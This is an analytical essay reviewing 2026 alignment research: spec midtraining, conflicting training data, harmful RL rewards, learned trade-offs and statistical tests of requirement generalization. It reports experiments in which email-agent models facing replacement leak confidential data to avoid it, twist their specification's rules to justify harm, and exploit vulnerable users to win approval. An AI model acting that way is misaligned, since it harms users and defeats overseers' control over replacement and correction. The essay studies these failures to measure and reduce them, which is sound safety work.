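Examples alone often don't settle which value a model should learn. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on conversations expressing preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could reflect a general preference for affordable things, one for American things, or no wider value.

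The method adds a stage called midtraining between pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and fine-tuning on good behaviour. During midtraining, the model trains on many synthetic documents that discuss its specification and the reasons behind it. One model trained on documents that explained the cheese preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explained them by American identity. Both then trained on identical conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first model's answers favoured cheaper art, transport and fashion, while the second model's answers were more pro-American on politics and culture.

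Li and colleagues also tried midtraining on a more serious problem. In their tests, a model works as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and has a chance to prevent this by doing harm, for example by leaking confidential data. The fine-tuning data contained only simple conversations without tools. These are the rates of misaligned actions:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
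|---|---|---|
| Before alignment training | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on good answers with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The advantage shrinks with plenty of fine-tuning data. On Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning alone caught up when given up to 80,000 examples that included reasoning, and both approaches came close to zero.

Explanations also made models less likely to use a specification's rules against it. Some models that had learned five rules without explanations reinterpreted those rules to justify harmful actions. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases. Adding the reasons behind each rule cut the figure to 2%, while adding the same amount of text in the form of more detailed rules cut it only to 12%. Both additions lowered misalignment overall, but the reasons seem to have made the rules harder to twist.

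### What a little conflicting data can undo

In midtraining, the documents and the later examples support each other. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when they don't. It uses an invented world in which an AI clerk assigns ships' crews to trading runs. The clerk can either follow a charter, which ranks the crews by rules such as who has had the fewest runs this year, or choose the cheapest crew.

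They midtrained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on documents describing clerks with one motive or the other. The documents came to 190 million tokens, counting repeats. They then fine-tuned each copy on 8,192 assignments in which both motives lead to the same choice, and tested it on assignments in which they differ. For a second set of copies, they replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive:

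| Motive in the documents | Followed it after ambiguous examples | Followed it with 2% conflicting examples |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Lowest cost | 92% | 46% |

The result is less strange than the 2% figure makes it seem. A model that follows either motive gets all the ambiguous examples right, so those examples don't favour the motive from midtraining. Only the 164 conflicting examples in fine-tuning distinguish the motives, and they all favour the other one. If most of the remaining examples had shown the model following the charter at extra cost, they would have worked against the conflicting ones.

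Even so, real training data will often contain a few mistakes of this kind, and ordinary conversation wouldn't reveal the damage. The two charter-trained copies described and endorsed the charter about equally often, but only one usually followed it. The copy with conflicting examples also followed the charter less when doing so was more expensive.

Baines and colleagues then repeated the test of harmful email agents, replacing some of the good examples with ones that opposed the specification. Without conflicting examples, midtrained Qwen2.5-32B misbehaved 6% of the time. With 2% conflicting examples the rate was 31%, and with 20% it was 67%, about the same as before alignment training. Midtraining still helped, since a model that had skipped it misbehaved 65% of the time with 2% conflicting examples. Qwen3-32B was more resistant and returned to its original rate only when 80% of the examples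 opposed the specification.

In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules. Midtraining on documents about all seven raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. The gains were even smaller when the documents described those two rules without worked examples. So explaining a value in midtraining partly carries over to behaviour that fine-tuning doesn't demonstrate, but much less reliably than Li and colleagues' headline results might suggest.

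The cheese result was also inconsistent across models. If documents and examples reinforce each other, their joint effect should exceed the sum of their separate effects. Baines and colleagues tested this for both values in six models and found a significant positive interaction in seven of the twelve cases, though one of the seven was only marginal.

Most of these experiments used a single training run per condition, and the shipping task is artificial. Developers may also have better midtraining methods than those they publish. But the repeat of the email test used Li and colleagues' released data and model components where available, so the weakness is not limited to the artificial task.

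### When the reward favours harm for some users

Later reinforcement learning can conflict with earlier safety training in the same way. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to please simulated users. Half of the users would be happiest with a bad answer. For example, an aspiring fashion model wants to hear that smoking is a good way to stay thin. The researchers measured how much more harmfully each chat model treated this half of the users than the other half.

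| Environment | Harmful behaviour | Correlation between model size and harm |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot | Encouraging an existing problem | −0.84 |
| General advice | Encouraging a new risky habit | +0.81 |
| Political questions | Agreeing with the user's politics | +0.72 |

Larger models were safer as therapists and more harmful elsewhere. To find out why, the researchers gradually made the general-advice environment more like the therapy one. Telling the chatbot that it was a therapist removed the link between model size and harm. When the researchers stated each user's vulnerability outright and removed the differences in writing style that had revealed it, the results came close to those for therapy. The larger models apparently made better use of the available cues, both those that signaled a need for caution and those that showed which users wanted approval. As in the two-case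 example, a network that can represent the context can learn a different habit for each context.

In the therapy environment, answers could also earn a high reward through harmless features, such as asking the user questions, so reward and safety did not truly conflict. The larger models generally found these safer ways to earn a high reward.

The paper's title attributes these effects to safety training, but it was the effect of model size that reversed between environments. Eshuijs and colleagues isolated safety training only in the therapy environment, where they gave the same reinforcement learning to two 7-billion-parameter models that had no chat training. Both became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, while 7-billion-parameter chat models mostly did not. This is good evidence that earlier training can protect a model against a conflicting reward, although chat training teaches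 more than safety. They did not test whether it protects models or makes them worse in the other two environments.

The models' behaviour before reinforcement learning was a poor predictor of their behaviour afterwards. Three of the Qwen models initially treated the two kinds of user the same, but the 4-billion-parameter model ended up more exploitative than the smaller ones.

### A case for learning from conflict

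Conflicting data may undo good behaviour, but Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, use a mathematical model of evolution to argue against giving an AI one consistent objective. In their model, each agent chooses between completing its task and obeying a rule of conduct, and the environment rewards one of the two actions. Agents that take the rewarded action leave copies of themselves, and the rest leave none.

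Suppose that the task action earns the reward in 80% of generations and the conduct action in 20%, and that all copies of the agent face the same outcome. A copy that always chooses the task succeeds 80% of the time. But if every copy does this, the whole population dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. If a share $f$ of the copies chooses the task and each success leaves $m$ copies, the long-run growth rate is

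$$0.8\log(mf) + 0.2\log\big(m(1-f)\big)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $0.8/f = 0.2/(1-f)$, so the best share is $f = 0.8$. An individual following this mixture succeeds with a probability of only $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68\%$. The table takes $m = 2$ and ten generations, of which eight reward the task:

| Share choosing the task | Success rate of an individual | Population after ten generations, starting from 1 |
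|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 70% | 62% | 5.3 |
| 80% | 68% | 6.9 |
| 90% | 74% | 4.4 |
| 100% | 80% | 0 |

The mixture does better because all the copies share the same risk, and varying their choices makes it less likely that they all fail together. If their outcomes were independent, always choosing the task would be best for the population too.

This result is about survival under uncertainty and describes good judgement poorly. The 20% of copies that obey the rule do so at random, so 80% still break it when conduct matters. An agent that could tell from the situation which action the environment would reward should always choose that action. The mixture is a compromise made without that information, like the constant model's compromise in the two-case example.

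### Fixed weights and learned trade-offs

A more useful part of the argument concerns how an agent should weigh its objectives when situations differ. Let $u_T$ be how much is at stake for the task and $u_C$ how much is at stake for conduct. An agent with fixed weights $\theta_T$ and $\theta_C$ chooses the task with probability

$$\sigma(\theta_T u_T - \theta_C u_C)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry model. Such an agent has a price. In an example with 144 kinds of situation, the best weights are 2.18 for the task and 2.98 for conduct. When $u_C = 2.5$, people in this example never reward breaking the rule. The agent breaks it 0.5% of the time when the task stakes are 1, but 29% when they are 3 and 78% when they are 4. The fine-tuned shipping clerks showed a similar weakness when the cost of following the charter rose.

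The alternative is an agent that learns from experience. For each kind of situation, it counts how many times it has been there, $n$, and how many of those times the task earned the reward, $k$. It then chooses the task with probability

$$\frac{1+k}{2+n}$$

This converges to a trade-off where people sometimes reward each action, and to a near-prohibition where they never reward the task. After 20,000 generations, its growth rate was 0.005 per generation below that of a perfect policy, compared with 0.074 below for the best fixed weights. Over a hundred generations at those rates, the learning population would fall to about 61% of the size of a perfectly adapted one, and the fixed-weight population to less than 0.1%.

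This comparison favours the learner because it keeps a separate record for each of 144 situations, while the fixed policy has only two weights. The learner benefits from being able to respond differently in each situation and from an environment that gives it feedback on which response is right. Brennan and colleagues point out that keeping the objectives separate is not the source of the advantage, since a single score per action could produce the same choices. In a new kind of situation, the learner uses its starting guess of 50%.

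The model also predicts how long good conduct lasts. Suppose that an agent has seen the environment reward conduct $n_H$ times in some situation, and then moves to a test environment that rewards only task completion. After $n$ experiences there, it breaks the rule with probability

$$\frac{1+n}{2+n_H+n}$$

| Experiences that rewarded conduct | Later experiences before it breaks the rule half the time | Later experiences before a first violation is likely |
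|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

Longer good experience is harder to undo, but the time to the first violation grows only with the square root of its length. The last column also assumes that someone checks one decision per experience. If many copies act at once, the first violation by any of them comes sooner.

All of this protection depends on memory. An agent that moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new outcome gradually forgets older ones. After seven contrary experiences, it breaks the rule at least half the time, however long its earlier training lasted. We don't know which of the two learners a language model resembles more. The shipping clerks seem closer to the forgetful one, because 164 examples could reverse their behaviour, but they had learned mostly from documents, not from rewarded choices.

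Brennan and colleagues also ran experiments with small neural networks, which suggest that both the training target and the retention of experience affect how well learned conduct lasts. They say the experiments don't establish that the same mechanisms operate in deployed language models. They also don't claim that learned conduct will be good, since an environment that rewards bad behaviour would teach it just as effectively.

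The conclusions of the two studies are easier to reconcile than they first appear. Brennan and colleagues' agent does well when its experience shows which objective should win in each situation, even though the objectives conflict. Liu and colleagues varied how similar the values were, but not how clearly the training data settled conflicts between them. Dissimilar values with clear examples of how to balance them might be as robust as a coherent set, but neither study tested this.

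## Can success on many requirements guarantee success on new ones?

Developers can't train a model on every demand it will face, so they need to know whether success on some demands extends to the rest. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, turn this into a mathematical problem. They define a requirement, which they call a proxy, as a loss $\ell$ that scores behaviour, a distribution $D$ of situations in which to score it, and a threshold $\tau$ for the highest acceptable average loss. All the requirements that make up what people want form a pool, $\mathcal{T}$, in which each has some probability of being drawn. The aim is to find a model $h$ with a low value of

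$$\Pr_{(\ell, D, \tau) \sim \mathcal{T}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[\ell(h,x)] > \tau\,\Big]$$

which is the chance that the model violates a requirement drawn at random. They call this Aligned-PAC learning, after "probably approximately correct" learning, the standard theory of learning from random examples. Baxter also drew tasks at random from a pool, but allowed a separate output for each task, whereas here one model must meet every requirement.

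Their main example is a self-driving car that learns by imitating human drivers. On a wide road, a model can lower its average loss by predicting more exactly where a person would steer, although a little to the left or right makes no difference to safety. Hazards are so rare that they barely affect the average. To put invented numbers on this, suppose that one situation in a thousand is a hazard. The requirements are an imitation loss of at most 0.15 in ordinary driving and a collision in at most 2% of hazards:

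| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation loss in ordinary driving | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Collisions in hazards | 8% | 1% |
| Average loss over all driving | 0.020 | 0.120 |
| Average loss with hazards weighted equally | 0.050 | 0.065 |
| Requirements violated | 1 | 0 |

Model A has the better average under both weightings because its closer imitation offsets its collisions. Thresholds prevent this because a model gets no credit for lowering its imitation loss below 0.15. A weighted sum with enough weight on hazards would also favour model B, but engineers would have to find that weight, and the total could still rise while one objective got worse, as happened in preference training.

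Counting violations treats a narrow miss the same as a disaster, so a change that fixes two trivial failures but causes a serious new one can still lower the count. One remedy is to give serious requirements more probability in the pool. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also analyse a version that squares the amount by which a loss exceeds its threshold.

### Testing a finished model

For a model that is already trained, they give a simple test. Each loss must lie between 0 and 1.

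1. Draw $n$ new requirements at random from the pool.
2. Draw $k$ new examples for each requirement and compute the model's average loss on them.
3. Accept the model only if every average is at or below its threshold.

Suppose that a developer wants to be 95% sure of rejecting any model that misses more than 5% of requirements by over 0.1. With 35 examples, a requirement that the model misses by that much produces a failing average at least half the time. If more than 5% of the pool is like this, each draw has at least a 2.5% chance of exposing the model, and the chance that 120 draws all fail to do so is at most

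$$(1 - 0.025)^{120} \approx 4.8\%$$

The test therefore takes 120 requirements and 4,200 examples. In general, for a share $\epsilon$ of requirements, a margin $\gamma$ and an error rate $\delta$, it takes

$$n = \frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}, \qquad k = \frac{\ln 2}{2\gamma^2}$$

both rounded up. With $\delta$ at 5%, this gives:

| Share of requirements missed | Margin | New requirements | Examples for each | Total examples |
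|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 | 120 | 35 | 4,200 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 120 | 139 | 16,680 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 600 | 35 | 21,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 5,992 | 35 | 209,720 |

These numbers are the same for a tiny network and the largest language model, because the developer chooses the model before drawing the requirements.

However, the test can fail good models. Suppose every requirement allows a 10% failure rate and a model's true rate is 5%. With 35 examples per requirement, the model passes a single requirement about 90% of the time, but it passes all 120 less than once in 100,000 attempts. A model with a true rate of 1% passes all 120 about 95% of the time. Using more examples per requirement makes the test fairer. By the same reasoning, 60 requirements with 231 examples each protect equally well against bad models, and the model with a 5% failure rate passes all 60 about 96% of the time. This version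 needs over three times as many examples in total but half as many requirements, so it is a better choice if requirements are harder to write than examples.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also show how to estimate the "mis-alignment gap", which is the average squared violation across the pool minus the average across the training requirements. This takes much more data. To estimate the gap to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, their simplest method needs about 14,000 new requirements and 561,000 examples. A more refined method needs fewer examples, but they prove that in the worst case the number of new requirements must grow with the inverse square of the permitted error. A small gap also doesn't by itself show that a model does well on new requirements, because a model that fails equally often on old and new ones has no gap.

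### What does a pass certify?

The guarantee is that a bad model passes at most 5% of the time, but the chance that a passing model is bad can be much higher than 5%. If 90% of the models that a developer tests are bad, and the good ones pass only 20% of the time, 69% of the models that pass could be bad. Repeated attempts also weaken the guarantee. If a developer tests twenty bad models, each on new requirements, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 64%. A developer who uses the results to improve a model needs new requirements for the next test.

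The guarantee also covers only requirements from the pool. If none of them concerns, say, how an agent behaves when it expects to be replaced, a model can pass and still behave badly in that situation.

The paper dates from October 2026 and seems to have no published replies yet, but an earlier essay, *Giving AIs safe motivations*, contains an argument against accepting any fixed rate of failure. It describes the most fundamental problem in controlling an AI's motives as "generalization without room for mistakes". If a single violation could be catastrophic, a 5% limit is far too loose. Lowering it to one in a million would take about six million requirements and 210 million examples.

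Winer (2026) describes a different approach to rare failures in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. The Alignment Research Center hopes to use the structure of the algorithm a model has learned to estimate how often the model would fail catastrophically, even if nobody has ever seen it fail. This is still a research goal, but it relies on information that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's test does not use. Their results concern only behaviour, so two networks with the same outputs have the same chance of passing, however different they are inside. A pass is therefore evidence that good behaviour generalizes, but it can't show whether general features are the reason.

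Developers already test models on requirements held back from training, though seldom on random ones. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on benchmarks that the agents had not used for tuning. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose these benchmarks to test the same mechanism of failure in a new scenario, subject or format, because a fix for one mechanism need not work on another. For example, the held-back benchmark for attacks that hide instructions in text the model reads used agentic tasks. This is good evidence that a fix for a known failure carries over to new settings, but it is a narrower test than one using requirements drawn at random from everything people want.

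### Training a model to meet every requirement

To train on many requirements at once, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua adapt boosting, an established technique that repeatedly trains models while shifting the emphasis to whatever earlier ones got wrong. Their version, proxy-boosting, starts with equal weights on $n$ training requirements and repeats three steps:

1. Train a model to minimize the weighted average of the losses.
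2. Draw at least one new example for each requirement and compute $v_i$, the model's loss on it minus the threshold.
3. Multiply each requirement's weight by $e^{\eta v_i}$, where $\eta$ sets the speed, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

At the end, the algorithm keeps the models from all rounds and picks one at random each time it acts.

With $\eta = 0.05$, a requirement that the model misses by 0.4 gains about 2% in weight before rescaling, and one that it meets with 0.4 to spare loses about 2%. After a hundred such rounds, the weight of the first has grown about 55-fold relative to the second. COVER, Lu and Jiang's method for preference training, also raises the weight of an objective that is falling behind, but without a guarantee that every objective will reach an acceptable level.

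Proxy-boosting has such a guarantee under two assumptions. One is that a single model could meet practically every requirement in the pool with a margin $\gamma$ to spare. The other is that each round of training finds a model whose weighted loss is within $\xi$ of the best possible, where $\xi$ is smaller than $\gamma$. If $\rho = \gamma - \xi$, then with probability $1-\delta$ the random mixture meets every training requirement with at least $\rho/4$ to spare after

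$$B = \frac{32\,\ln\big((n+1)/\delta\big)}{\rho^2}$$

rounds. For 100 requirements, $\rho = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that is about 24,400 rounds, each of which trains a model. For 10,000 requirements it is only about 39,100, so adding requirements is cheap compared with the cost of the first few. The formula gives a number of rounds that is always enough, and fewer may do in practice, but nobody could train a large language model anew thousands of times.

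The guarantee applies to the average loss over the mixture of models. Suppose two requirements each allow a loss of 0.3. One model has losses of 0 and 0.5 on them, and another has losses of 0.5 and 0. Choosing between the models with equal probability gives an average loss of 0.25 on both requirements, although each model exceeds the limit on one of them. That may be acceptable for a writing assistant, but it would be alarming in a self-driving car that picked one of the models at the start of each trip.

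The guarantee assumes that a single model does well on every requirement. This rules out true trade-offs, such as the constant model's in the two-case example, unless the thresholds are loose enough for a compromise to pass. Gradients can conflict as long as some model can satisfy all the objectives, but this conflict does not improve the guarantee.

The assumption about training is just as strong. It must hold for every set of weights that the algorithm tries, and for the expected loss as well as the loss on the training data. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua present it as a premise and don't claim that gradient descent always satisfies it. Madan and colleagues found that shared networks trained on cars and viewing angles did worse than separate ones, which is a reason to doubt the assumption.

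### How many training requirements are enough?

Meeting every training requirement doesn't guarantee success on new ones, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many it would take. They note that simple bounds exist when the learner chooses from a limited number of models and knows each one's exact expected losses. If there are $M$ possible models, one that meets all $n$ training requirements will, with probability $1-\delta$, violate at most a share $\epsilon$ of the pool once

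$$n \ge \frac{1}{\epsilon}\ln\frac{M}{\delta}$$

For a million models, with $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 5%, 337 requirements are enough. But a network with 7 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has $2^{112{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, and the same formula gives about 1.6 trillion requirements. Baxter's bound has a similar problem. Real networks probably need far fewer requirements than these bounds imply, since training doesn't choose freely among all possible settings, but no theory yet predicts how many.

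A theory would need a measure of how much the requirements have in common. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards (2026)* provides one for a related problem, in which a learner must offer a short list of answers without knowing which reward function is the right one. Its "alignment dimension" is the largest number of answer pairs for which every combination of preferences is possible. The paper proves that if this number has no limit, learning is impossible with any finite amount of data. For the same reason, if meeting some requirements reveals nothing about the others, training on a few can't help with the rest.

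For now the evidence has to come from experiments. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, used reinforcement learning to teach an 8-billion-parameter model to obey requirements that a program can check, such as using a certain word at least three times. The model's score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 on a test of the 25 older types of requirement used in training, and from 25.5 to 44.6 on 58 types absent from training. The skill carried over, but the new types are also harder by design, so the remaining gap is difficult to interpret.

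Pyatkin and colleagues found that training on a larger and more varied set of requirements improved results on new types. However, when they added between 5 and 25 older types to 29 others, the number of older types added affected results on unseen types less than results on the older types. In *VerIF (2025)*, training on only five broad types of requirement also improved performance on most types in a standard test, with larger gains on the types covered in training.

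### Which requirements should developers choose?

A model can succeed on new requirements from a pool and still fail to do what people want, if the pool leaves out something important. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, show this with the training requirements that Pyatkin and colleagues published. These concern mainly the wording and format of an answer, not whether it does the task. Goldstein and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on them and another on their own set, in which most of the reward depends on the content that each document or section must contain:

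| Test | Before training | Format requirements | Content and format requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older format requirements | 71.2% | 76.4% | 72.3% |
| 58 other format requirements | 27.0% | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| Documents with required content | 42.3% | 45.1% | 82.2% |
| Broader test written by experts | 39.2% | 37.4% | 40.1% |
| Second broader test | 32.4% | 31.6% | 32.7% |

The model trained on format generalized well within its own pool of requirements, improving by 16 points on types of format requirement it had not trained on. But its median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5, and to 18 with longer training. Some answers contained little more than the required words.

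Adding content requirements prevented the collapse. The prompts in the two training sets also differed in topic and layout, but there was still no collapse when Goldstein and colleagues used a version of their set with a layout closer to that of the other set. However, the second model did not generalize broadly. It gained 40 points on documents like those it had trained on, but less than one point on each of the two broader tests.

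Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that how to choose the pool is an open problem, and warn that many near-duplicate requirements may leave important parts of a task uncovered. They suggest using an AI agent to write requirements from a description of the intended behaviour and to look for gaps by studying how models fail. Such an agent might have the same blind spots as the model it tests. Adapting the requirements to the model's failures may reveal more serious problems, but it violates the 120-requirement test's assumption that requirements are drawn independently from a fixed pool.
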